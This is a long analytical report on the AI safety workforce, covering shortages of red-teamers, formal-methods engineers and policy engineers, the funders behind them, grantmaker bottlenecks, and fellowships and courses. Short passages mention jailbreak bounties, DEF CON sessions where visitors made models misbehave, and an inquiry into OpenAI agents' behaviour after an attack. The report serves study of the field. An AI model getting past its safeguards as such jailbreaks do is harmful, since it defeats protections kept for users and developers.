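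Slow hiring procedures also lengthen the time to fill a post. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months, including two tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team. That post would have counted as hard to fill even if the first applicant had been ideal.

Other evidence from the same interviews supports the employers. One recruiter phoned applicants and found that some could not discuss the experience on their own CVs. Another organisation found that people with impressive operational backgrounds did surprisingly badly in trials, while someone with a less obvious background did well. These findings might justify rejecting some strong-looking applicants, but they are also a reason to test more people and rely less on CVs.

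The sample of 18 professionals leans towards people with a grievance, since most came forward after reading the same team's previous article. The interviewers also did not separate those who had found work from those still looking. Few of the jobs described seem close to the three roles. Nobody appears to have followed rejected candidates to see how they performed elsewhere. An employer could get better evidence by hiring a few people from just below its usual threshold and comparing their work with their colleagues' after a year.

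### Pay, place and citizenship

A qualified person may also be unable or unwilling to take the job. METR's research post is on site in Berkeley, California, and open to applicants in the United States. In an older advertisement, for a *Head of People*, METR offers to sponsor visas but warns that sponsorship does not always succeed. According to the review, people in governance jobs usually have to live in or near Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree.

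Each such condition further reduces the number of candidates. In an invented example, 100 people in the world could do a certain job. Of these, 40 are allowed to work in the United States, 20 of those 40 would live in Berkeley, and 10 of those 20 would give up shares in an AI company. The employer may truthfully report a shortage of talent even though 90 other people could do the work. A remote post or an office in a second country could therefore help as much as a new training course.

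Salary was the most common hiring problem in the SANS survey. Anthropic pays red-teamers more than the UK institute does, which suggests that public employers have this problem too. METR, unusually, can pay most of what its competitors pay.

The lack of experienced people is the best supported of the three explanations, because Teichman and SANS found it in largely separate groups of employers. Location and citizenship requirements certainly exist, but nobody has measured how many candidates they exclude. Poor selection is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from people it may have harmed. The three problems also reinforce one another. Employers who hire only in one city, and only people they already know, will run out of senior candidates sooner, and if they train few juniors, they will be short of experienced staff later.

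### Does hiring only move people around?

If METR doubled its staff by hiring from other safety organisations, it would solve its own staffing problem, but the field as a whole would gain much less. In an online argument about how far METR has hired people already in the field, Barnes said that only two or three of its employees had held full-time technical AI safety jobs before they joined. A critic replied that about half the people on the staff list had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and named 14 of them, including Barnes. The critic thought they would probably be doing related work if METR did not exist.

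Barnes went through the list and noted that some people had joined as students, others had worked in grantmaking or policy, and several had only done short projects. She accepted that she had overstated an earlier version of her claim. Another participant, who valued non-technical talent more highly than technical safety work, agreed that METR had taken less talent than Anthropic or OpenAI. For comparison, Barnes named 30 people with several years of technical safety experience whom she associated with Anthropic, though she expected to be wrong about two or so.

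They mostly disagreed about what counts as a loss. METR seems to have taken few people who had already done full-time technical research, but it has taken more if grantmakers, organisers and promising students also count as scarce. A student who would otherwise have gone into an unrelated industry is a gain for the field on either definition, but no one can observe what the 14 would have done. METR's vacancies therefore measure what METR needs, and adding up every employer's vacancies would overstate how many new people the field has to train.

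### Formal-methods engineers

Probably very few formal-methods engineers can lead a large proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) says "maybe a few hundred" people worldwide can write proofs like seL4's, and labels this a wild guess. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) also describe the community as relatively small. They approached 56 practitioners and interviewed 30, from 17 institutions. Fourteen were students, mostly doctoral, and 13 were senior researchers. Only three called themselves software developers or proof engineers, although 27 of the interviews covered industrial projects. The researchers found most of their interviewees through professional contacts, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many practitioners there are. It suggests, though, that a search for the job title would miss most of the people who do the work.

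Estimates based on counts of software users are much larger. *Lessons for Interactive Theorem Proving Researchers from a Survey of Coq Users* (2023) describes proof assistants such as Coq (now called Rocq), Isabelle and Lean as having many active users in universities and industry. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), one member put the chat's membership at 12,000. Another asked whether more than 1,000 applications to the company Axiom Math meant there were tens of thousands of Lean users, but a third pointed out that the company was also hiring machine-learning engineers. Both kinds of estimate could be right. Thousands of people, including many mathematicians and students, may have written a proof in Lean, while perhaps a few hundred could verify an operating system.

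There are few formal-methods engineers, but there are also few jobs for them, so their small number is not yet a shortage. One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees called verification "ridiculously expensive", and another thought it did not yet make sense for most companies. Some trained people have left the field. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) recalls working mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015, then turning to automated testing because verification had so little practical impact. He has now returned to help build verified software for running language models, and used Lean for the first time with AI's help. Others who left could also return, but a count of current engineers would not include them.

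A sudden rise in demand would still be hard to meet. Ten proofs as large as seL4's, at 20 person-years each, would occupy 100 people for two years. If Kleppmann's guess is about right, that is a large share of the people qualified. Donaldson adds that even a group of experts may find the work hard to divide, since a small change to the code can require a large change to the proof. Most likely, these engineers are rare but not yet in short supply for AI governance. The evidence is weak because it consists of one guess, one set of interviews and some counts of users.

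### Policy engineers

There is no basis for even a rough headcount of policy engineers, because the title covers different jobs and the review found almost nothing public about what governance employers need. The review cites some unpublished data that indicates high demand for people with both technical and policy knowledge. From a few governance interviews, Teichman identified a narrower gap: many technically strong candidates did not know how government works, such as which agencies exist or what powers a regulator has, and they could not learn all of it by reading.

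The compliance version of the job looks easier to fill. In the SANS survey, 30% of respondents said their organisations had created or filled posts for AI governance analysts, though SANS did not separate the two. The share of respondents who needed specialists for new roles because of regulation rose from 23% to 53% in a year, but the regulations listed concern cybersecurity, finance and defence, not AI specifically. The survey's claim that regulation now affects hiring at 95% of organisations also needs caution, because 38% said in answer to another question that no regulation had affected their hiring.

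A shortage of people who can draft technical rules for frontier models is plausible but unproven, and a general shortage of policy engineers is doubtful. The evidence is weaker for policy engineers than for the other two roles.

### AI red-teamers

Experienced AI red-teamers are probably in short supply. The evidence is better than for the other two roles, but most of it concerns people in related jobs. SANS found that 23% of respondents' organisations had created or filled posts for AI red team specialists, so demand extends well beyond AI developers. An analysis cited in the review found that nearly half of the AI developers' vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills, yet very few programmes train people in AI security. The long searches for senior security staff and METR's difficulties also suggest a shortage, although METR's researchers do more evaluation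 than red-teaming.

Not everyone who tests models is in short supply. Employers find entry-level security staff easily, and the fellowships have far more applicants than places. No comparable figures seem to exist for the biologists, lawyers and other subject experts who judge whether an answer is dangerous. An AI developer may need only a few of them for a few weeks, so their scarcity would depend more on how many can get time away from their usual jobs than on how many exist.

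## Who pays for their work and training?

In 2017, donors gave about $9 million to AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Foundations publish many of their grants, so their funding is the easiest to trace. Companies rarely say what they spend on the three roles.

| Source | Mostly pays for | Example |
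|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Salaries at non-profits, fellowships, new organisations | $36 million for Redwood Research |
| Research agencies | Research projects and proof tools | £59 million for the UK's Safeguarded AI programme |
| Frontier developers | Their own staff, fellowships, bounties | $320,000–$405,000 a year for a red-teamer at Anthropic |
| Ordinary firms | Compliance staff and software | About 42 hours of work at one start-up |

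### The foundations

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compares it with other funders. The average grant sizes below are calculated from the bulletin's figures.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
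|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1.8M | $1B | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | – | $350M | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $390,000 | $30M | 8 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | – | $100M | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $370,000 | $20M | 2 |
| Manifund | $6M | $26,000 | $6M | 1 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | – | $250M | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | – | $20M | 2 |
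| BlueDot Impact | $0 | – | $4M | 1 |

These nine funders gave about $541 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.78 billion in 2026. Coefficient's share would fall from 74% to 56%, which fits the estimate of "likely way over 50%" in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Both percentages are rough because the 2025 figure for Coefficient covers only its public grants, some money is counted twice when funders give to one another, and the Longview forecast doubles its first-half total.

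*Talent Constraints* notes that Coefficient Giving does not fund some whole categories of project, and because Coefficient is so large, their founders have few other places to apply. Coefficient also acknowledges that many of its best grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source. Each dollar such a grantee raises elsewhere can let it accept roughly one more dollar from Coefficient, so a new funder can have more effect than its own budget suggests.

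These totals aren't broken down by occupation, so they don't show how much reaches red-teamers, policy engineers or formal-methods engineers. Coefficient's average grant would pay a small team for a year, while Manifund's would support one person for a few months. The largest grants support whole organisations. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

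In September 2026 Coefficient also launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new organisations. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. The same post describes a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, which hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027. Some may be able to write machine-checked proofs, but the institute is recruiting for AI safety research in general.

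Small grants probably suit some of this work better than the rest. O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 experts where an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Tests of models' cyberattack abilities scored well. The experts considered eight areas important but too difficult for that budget, including access control and the security of software supply chains, where formal methods might help. Only three or four people rated some of the areas, so this is weak evidence for any particular grant, but it suggests that funders interested in secure infrastructure should expect to spend more money over a longer period.

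### Money that depends on AI companies' shares

Much of the expected growth comes from the companies whose models need testing. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. It gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It has since pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", and planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. AI resilience includes model safety, protecting young users and preparing for epidemics, so red-teamers will receive only part of the money.

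Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* reported that the fund still needed shareholders' approval in October and might give money directly to people harmed by AI. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

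80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would be $1.9 billion to $5 billion a year, about one to three times what the nine funders expected to give in 2026. The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody knows what share these donors will give to AI safety.

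A fall in AI share prices could also reduce what old and new donors can give at the same time. Chen (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who funds SFF, have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. One of the people he consulted thought the chance of an 80% fall within two years was, if anything, above 10%. If a donor couldn't fulfil a pledge after such a fall, a non-profit that had relied on it to hire twenty evaluators would have to lay some of them off and might struggle to rehire them.

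### Research agencies

Research agencies mostly pay for projects, and the people working on them learn on the job. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. The programme's researchers develop mathematical languages for describing a system and its surroundings, and tools for proving that an AI system will stay within agreed limits.

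If a year of one researcher's work costs £150,000 with overheads, the £59 million budget would pay for about 390 person-years, or nearly 100 people for four years. It would add far fewer new formal-methods engineers, because university researchers who win such grants often have the relevant skills already.

DARPA, which paid for the HACMS drone project, has followed it with PROVERS, a programme meant to let ordinary software engineers keep proofs up to date as they change their code. If it succeeds, it could increase the supply of verified software more than spending the same money on doctorates would, because experts would spend less time on routine proof repair. Its contractors would still need experts to build the tools.

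### Developers and ordinary firms

Frontier developers pay specialists mainly by employing them, but they also pay some outsiders. In late 2025 Anthropic offered its research fellows $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. The fellowship trains people and also lets Anthropic assess them as potential hires, so the company keeps some of the benefit.

Developers pay outside red-teamers through contracts and bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting a flaw. They rarely publish contract prices, but bounty amounts are public. In 2025 OpenAI raised its highest reward for a security flaw to $100,000, and Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. At $25,000 each, someone would need to find 13 universal jailbreaks in a year to earn the lowest salary in Anthropic's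 advertisement for a red-team engineer. Bounties are therefore useful extra income for people with other jobs, but a poor way to support a beginner, who may work for months and find nothing.

Ordinary firms pay for policy engineers from the same budgets as product development. The industrial-training start-up that prepared for the EU AI Act spent about 42 hours on its three follow-up actions, not counting the workshop. At $100 an hour, that would cost $4,200. A firm like this will probably ask an existing employee to learn the rules before creating a new post. Banks and large software companies can afford dedicated staff, but their accounts don't usually separate AI governance from other compliance work.

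### What does one more specialist cost?

A funder who wants more specialists could pay for a fellowship place, a doctoral studentship or an evaluator's salary. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- **Fellowship place.** The fellow spends four months (17 weeks) on Anthropic's late-2025 terms. A mentor who costs as much as the evaluator below spends a tenth of that time on the fellow.
- **Doctoral studentship.** The student takes four years in the UK. Each year costs £21,000 for living expenses, £5,000 for fees and £10,000 for equipment, travel and computing, at $1.35 to the pound. The university pays the supervisor. To produce one graduate every year, the funder has to support four students at once.
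- **Salaried evaluator.** The salary is $350,000, the middle of METR's advertised range for researchers, and the employer spends another 30% on taxes, benefits, office space and computing.

| Route | Yearly cost of one more person | If only 40% are additional |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship place | $141,000 | $352,000 |
| Doctoral studentship | $194,000 | $486,000 |
| Salaried evaluator | $455,000 | $1.14 million |

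The last column adjusts for people who would have entered AI safety anyway. MATS reports that about 80% of its earlier fellows went on to work in AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints*. If half of them would have done so without the program, MATS brought only 40% of its fellows into the field. The one-half figure is a guess, and so is applying the same 40% to students and evaluators.

The fellowship looks cheapest partly because its cost excludes the salary that follows. If a fellow then worked as an evaluator for five years, the total would be about $2.4 million, and the fellowship would be 6% of it. The salary also varies a lot between employers. At the AI Security Institute, the midpoint of the salary range for red-teamers plus the pension contribution is about $183,000 before other costs.

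A funder also cannot choose the cheapest training route for every role. Four months may be enough for a good programmer to start testing models, but not for a beginner to learn to lead a proof like seL4's.

Coefficient's planned $1 billion would pay about 2,200 evaluators $455,000 each for a year. By comparison, METR has around 35 staff. Philanthropists as a group could afford many more specialists than they now support, so either the specialists don't exist or the money isn't reaching them.

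### How a shortage of grantmakers leaves money unspent

A grantmaker finds projects, checks the plan and the people, and persuades whoever controls the money to fund them. *Talent Constraints* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, formerly of Coefficient, that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety. If the nine funders gave $1.78 billion in 2026, the average would be $30 million to $59 million per grantmaker. The bulletin's count of staff at the same funders is higher, at 107, probably because it includes people who do work other than investigating grants.

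Suppose a foundation has $300 million to give this year and five grantmakers, who can each investigate 20 grants averaging $2 million. Together they can give away $200 million, leaving $100 million unspent. To give away the rest, the foundation could hire three more grantmakers, make bigger grants or spend less time investigating each one.

The largest funders have mostly tried to hire more staff. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical safety team tripled over the same period. But Coefficient routinely hires fewer people than it planned, according to Muehlhauser, a managing director there (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026). In May it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. He expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually not be granted for another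 year.

Some of the shortage comes from how Coefficient chooses to work. It increasingly identifies a gap, such as a need for more specialised outside auditors, and looks for someone to found an organisation to fill it. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient closed one of its open calls to free up time for it. That may well be the better use of experienced staff, but it leaves nobody to read some ready-made proposals.

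The field can also lose people when grants are slow. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI developer and founded an organisation with a grant from Coefficient. Both had other job offers, and Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, thinks they would probably have taken them if the grant had been slower.

Hazell has said that the grantmaking posts need people with about six years' experience. Muehlhauser disagrees, and names four colleagues whom Coefficient hired during or soon after their studies. A reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. Junior grantmakers also need experienced managers, so Coefficient can take on only a few at a time, much like the research teams that cannot supervise more beginners.

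### Is the limit people or money?

Muehlhauser's post was a recruitment notice, so he had a reason to stress how much a new grantmaker could achieve. 80,000 Hours, which makes a similar case, discloses that it gets most of its funding from Coefficient. One commenter asked why money was unspent when he could immediately name five organisations, Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, that could each use another $10 million. The commenter had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF, which hires people for a month or two to investigate applicants and then gives away millions on their advice. He argued that if SFF's method works, Coefficient should be able to copy it.

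Another reader noted that Coefficient had already funded almost all five. Muehlhauser did not discuss them individually, but explained why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It wants a mix of funders, and money from anyone but Coefficient is scarcer.
- It could do useful work with more money, but less useful than Coefficient's other options.
- Coefficient funded it recently and cannot reassess every grantee every few months.
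- It is waiting for Coefficient to investigate.

The first point is a good argument for more funders. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) makes that argument, saying Coefficient probably could not grow even fivefold within two years. The second is a disagreement about standards, which more staff would not resolve. The last two result from having too few grantmakers, so he and the commenter largely agree on them.

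The commenter's point about SFF is strongest for organisations that funders already know well. Coefficient could promise such a group a larger second payment if it reaches agreed milestones, without investigating it from scratch again. SFF's method is less useful when the organisation doesn't exist yet, because SFF mainly responds to applications.

There may also be fewer good proposals than the commenter's list suggests. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed in a comment posted by March 2025 that a lack of staff had held back its giving. But his team looked for projects it had missed and was surprised by how few excellent ones were ready for funding. That search came before the largest increases in funding, and a team short of staff may not have searched very thoroughly.

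Funders could settle much of this by publishing, without naming applicants, how long each decision took and why they said no. They should separate "below our standard" from "no time to investigate", and record whether rejected applicants found money elsewhere or gave up. The best test would be for a funder to take twenty organisations that say they could use another $10 million, give it immediately to ten chosen at random, and count a year later how many specialists each of the twenty had hired and where those people had worked before.

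METR's growth may roughly test this without a trial. In May 2026 the commenter listed METR as able to use more money, and it has since secured large new funding commitments, although its chief executive says that talent is the limit. If METR is still about the same size at the end of 2027, more money was probably not what it needed. If it has doubled, mostly by hiring people from outside AI safety, the commenter was probably right.

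## Which training routes produce them?

People reach the three roles by five main routes: a doctorate, a mentored fellowship, a short course, an open competition, and a move from another career. The table gives one example of each. Several appear in Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a list of programmes that accept people from outside the usual university and company channels.

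| Route and example | Selection | Length | Content | Mentoring | Cost to the participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in formal verification | University admission | Three to six years | Original research, often with large proofs | A supervisor throughout | Years on a student's income |
| Fellowship: MATS | Tests, then a mentor's choice | 12 weeks, full time | One research project | A researcher and a research manager | Lost pay, less a $19,200 stipend and free housing |
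| Short course: ARENA | Python and some mathematics | Four to five weeks, full time | Programming for AI safety research | Group teaching | Lost pay (ARENA covers travel, food and lodging) |
| Competition: Apart's hackathons | Open to individuals worldwide | A weekend | A small research project | Little time for any | A weekend |
| Mid-career move: Heron's fellowship | Experience in cybersecurity | Four months, part time | A project on securing AI systems | Expert advisers | Spare time alongside a job |

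### Doctorates

Leading a proof as large as seL4's usually requires a doctorate or equivalent experience. 80,000 Hours says people with a background in computer science can also teach themselves formal verification, but it calls its own research on this career shallow.

Adam Chlipala runs one of the groups that train such people. According to MIT CSAIL's *Adam Chlipala* page, the group uses mathematical logic, including proof assistants, to improve how people develop software and hardware. Chlipala took just over four years to complete his doctorate. That is long enough, as twelve weeks is not, for a student to spend months on a proof that fails, discover which invariant was wrong and start again, with a supervisor who has probably made similar mistakes.

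The main cost to the student is lost pay. A doctoral student in the UK lives on about £21,000 a year, and the AI Security Institute's lowest advertised salary for a red-teamer is £65,000. Someone who could get that job would give up about £176,000 before tax over four years. Graduates can then go into industry or universities, so a donor who pays for a doctorate in verification may not get anyone who works on AI governance.

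A doctorate matters less in the other two roles. Published research helps candidates get some red-teaming jobs, but Anthropic also accepts published vulnerabilities as evidence of skill. Of the 72 alumni who answered a MATS survey in 2024, 20% had a doctorate and 40% had only a bachelor's degree.

### Mentored fellowships

Applicants to the MATS programme starting in January 2027 had to write two long answers, take a 20-minute reasoning test and name two referees. Those who wanted to do experimental research also had to take tests of research judgement and programming. According to MATS, the programming test takes three to five hours. Mentors then interview candidates or set them tasks, and rank the people they want.

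*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis apparently from inside the organisation, reports that about 2,200 people applied to the previous summer's round and about 120 received offers. In three earlier cohorts, scores on a commercial coding test helped predict who would get in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The weak correlation may partly result from selection, because mentors rated only accepted applicants, most of whom probably scored well. Even so, the analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

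Fellows spend the 12 weeks on a research project, with seminars and a budget for computing. In the 2024 survey, 72% called their mentors a major source of value and 82% said the same of other fellows. Fellows can then apply for a further 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and MATS says more than 80% of applicants receive the extension. The extension would give a red-teamer time to finish a substantial study, the kind of evidence the AI Security Institute asks for.

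MATS has tracks for systems security and for policy, but none specifically for formal methods. Apart Research's *Applications Open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* describes a programme closer to formal-methods work. Small teams work with a mentor on how to write specifications, check that they capture what people want, and make verification tools resistant to attack. Apart requires no particular background and pays stipends only to participants who need one to take part. *Apply to Mentor Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship by May 5th* gives the dates as June to September 2026.

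Apart's fellowship requires at least eight hours a week, or about 136 hours over four months. A doctoral student who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year puts in 7,360 hours over four years, about 54 times as many. The fellowship therefore can't replace a doctorate, but it could teach a good programmer to write and criticise a specification, or give someone with a verification background a first security project.

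GovAI and Horizon run two well-known policy fellowships. GovAI's summer fellowship takes place in London and Washington. For 2027, Larkin lists an "Applied Track" in London for people who work in communications, policy, operations or programme management. The track would suit someone who wants to draft rules more than someone who wants to write policy-as-code. Horizon places people with technical knowledge in US government offices and think tanks, where they can learn how agencies use their powers.

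Some AI companies run their own fellowships. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part in its programme since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. The publication rate is a good sign that fellows finish their projects, but it doesn't show what jobs they took next.

### What happens to the alumni

In late 2025 MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Its latest figure is 75%, for alumni who graduated before 2026. The newer figure includes people who have had less time to find a job, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the programme has got worse.

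"Working in AI safety" may also include people without an employer. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developents intend. This includes 49% who had a job or internship in it and 29% who were doing research independently. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, so the share of all alumni doing alignment work could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were doing it, to about 90%, if all of them were.

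The 80% figure has some outside support. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, and also found that around 80% still worked in AI safety. He judged this quickly and without a formal definition. He could include only people who mention the fellowship on their profile, and those who left the field may be less likely to mention it.

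About 11% of these alumni had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 7% among MATS alumni, 10% among GovAI alumni and 20% among alumni of ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. A second fellowship may be a sensible way to gain experience, but if each programme counts the same person as a success, their combined totals will overstate how many people they have trained.

None of these percentages measures the counterfactual effect. Suppose a programme accepts 100 people and narrowly rejects another 100 who are about equally good. Eighteen months later, 75 of the fellows work in AI safety. The programme's effect depends on what happened to the people it turned away:

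| | Fellows in AI safety | Rejected applicants in AI safety | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most applicants find another way in | 75 | 60 | 15 people |
| Few applicants find another way in | 75 | 20 | 55 people |

The programme could advertise the same 75% in both cases, although it brought almost four times as many people into the field in the second. MATS may be closer to the first case, because 30% of alumni in its 2024 survey said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way in.

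*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) looked for better evidence from 17 programmes, including MATS, Horizon, ARENA and Apart. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months but doesn't define the term. Talos, a European policy fellowship, gives counts (58 of 83 alumni), but only in an appeal for donations.

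Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who scored just above the admission cut-off with those who scored just below it. This works if luck largely decides which side of the cut-off they fall on. In the unsigned MATS analysis, application information explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, which suggests that luck matters a lot. The programmes already hold the scores, and researchers could find many outcomes on public profiles, but they would need a lawful basis for using applicants' data.

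A single programme would probably be too small for this comparison. With 30 fellows and 30 rejected applicants, the 15-point difference in the first row of the table would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so the true effect could be zero. With 300 in each group, the margin would be about 7 points. Several programmes would therefore have to pool their data and record which rejected applicants joined another fellowship. Otherwise, readers might mistake a finding that MATS is no better than its competitors for evidence that fellowships achieve nothing.

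Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to get strong people into the field faster, and that Coefficient Giving has investigated its impact in detail but hasn't published the results. Another reader had suggested choosing fellows at random, which Kidd opposed because mentors volunteer their time and want the best applicants. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters's proposal, which uses decisions MATS has already made. The same data could also show whether fellows found their first job sooner, as Kidd says MATS intends.

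Even a good comparison would not show whom employers would have hired instead of the fellows. If a fellow gets a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken, the fellow benefits but the field gains nobody. In *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey, 32 alumni mentioned skills when explaining how MATS had helped them, 30 mentioned a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. This gives some reason for concern, because a stronger CV helps alumni compete with other applicants and may save employers time, but doesn't make anyone better at finding flaws. Employers could help settle the question by recording, whenever they hire a fellow, whom they would otherwise have hired.

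### Short courses

ARENA, a course in London, teaches programmers the practical skills they need for AI safety research. Applicants need to know Python and the basics of linear algebra, calculus and probability. The course materials are free online, so people who don't get a place can work through them alone.

Many people take such courses to prepare for something longer. Clay found seven people who had gone directly between ARENA and MATS. Larkin lists a January 2027 AI Security Bootcamp in San Francisco for red-teamers and a BlueDot course on frontier AI governance for people interested in policy. A few weeks may be enough to teach a security engineer how language models work, but are unlikely to be enough for a beginner who also has to learn how to break into software.

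### Open competitions

At the DEF CON security conference in 2023, visitors tried in short sessions to make several companies' language models misbehave, and scored points when they succeeded. Such a session teaches little about designing a test or writing a report that a developer can use.

Apart Research's hackathons give entrants a weekend to finish a project. In 2023 Apart held 17 of them, with more than 1,000 participants and over 170 projects, or roughly six people per project. According to Apart, one entrant joined METR's technical staff largely because of a hackathon project, and another founded an AI safety research organisation. Apart chose these few examples for a funding appeal, so they can't show how much a typical participant gained.

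Contests in autumn 2026 included Apart's Swarm Alignment Hackathon and a White-Box Estimation Challenge run by ARC, an AI safety research group. Both appear to involve research more than attacking a finished product. Bug bounties are closer to a red-teamer's ordinary work, because participants have to find a real flaw and explain it well enough for the company to reproduce it.

Competitions are probably more useful for finding good people than for training them. A capable penetration tester who doesn't know anyone in AI safety could enter one and show an employer the result. If organisers published the rejected entries and the judges' reasons alongside the winners, employers would learn more and newcomers could see what separates a good finding from a trivial one.

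### Moving in mid-career

An experienced security engineer already knows how attackers work and how to report a flaw, and may only need to understand how models learn and behave. Several programmes now try to teach this without requiring people to become students again.

The *Heron AI Security Fellowship* is a four-month programme for experienced cybersecurity staff, who work in small teams with expert advisers and can take part remotely. *AI Security Fellowship*, a second advertisement apparently for the same programme, describes it as part-time. Applications closed around the turn of the year, so the fellows worked in 2026. By November, Larkin had also added M3, a new paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Anthropic Residency, which pays established technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months.

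The MATS Residency is longer and pays more. It lasts 6 to 24 months, with a salary of $155,000 to $285,000, and accepts up to 30 people a year. MATS interviews shortlisted applicants or gives them a paid work test. Residents choose their own research, so the program would suit a security researcher with a clear idea better than one who first needs to learn the subject.

Pay matters more at this stage of a career. A security engineer on $200,000 a year would give up about $46,000 in salary during the ordinary 12-week MATS fellowship and receive a $19,200 stipend, plus housing and meals. A single person might accept that, but someone with a mortgage and children probably couldn't. Part-time and salaried programmes avoid much of this problem. They could also ease the shortage of supervisors, since senior engineers who learn about AI can soon guide juniors, although the banks or hospitals they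 leave will have vacancies to fill.

People who move into policy engineering from privacy or compliance often look for a certificate. The best known is the AI Governance Professional certificate, which the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, awards to candidates who pass an exam. It can show an employer such as AAA that an applicant knows the main laws and risk frameworks. But an exam is a poor test of whether the applicant would notice that a logging tool records organisations when the law requires it to record individuals. A better test is to give applicants a short law and a sample of logs and ask what is missing.

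Technical staff who move into policy usually need to learn how government works. Larkin lists another new programme, the Longitude DC Intensive, for people making this move.

### Fellowships or university groups?

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a 2026 post addressed to donors, argues that they should train many more formal-methods engineers quickly. Its author expects AI to make serious cyberattacks cheap enough for a teenager with a few hundred dollars, and thinks that hospitals, utilities and small banks will be slow to defend themselves. The post proposes three kinds of training:

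- **An international fellowship.** Computer scientists would learn to secure important software with AI-assisted proofs, at sites such as Cambridge, Cape Town, Hong Kong and Berkeley, and then take their skills home.
- **A summer school.** Doctoral students, professors and industrial researchers who already know formal methods would learn about AI safety and how to use AI agents.
- **A bootcamp.** Software engineers anywhere could spend two to three months online learning to use AI tools for proof. They would also learn to tell valuable proofs from "proofslop", which looks impressive but assures little.

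Chlipala replied that universities already train people for this work well. He would bet that one American research group produces more highly skilled people than all AI safety fellowships combined. He accepted that more investment in fellowships could change the ratio. He added that American academic funding has recently become less reliable, so new donors could make a difference there.

Neither side gives figures on graduates. The post describes using an AI model to find errors in several well-known verification tools, including Rocq, that could make them accept a false proof. These errors are a reason to teach engineers to check their tools, but they are not evidence that a bootcamp can teach this. Chlipala cites his experience and his willingness to bet. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. The post describes work by someone who helped create Apart's secure program synthesis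 fellowship, and Chlipala invited interested donors to contact him.

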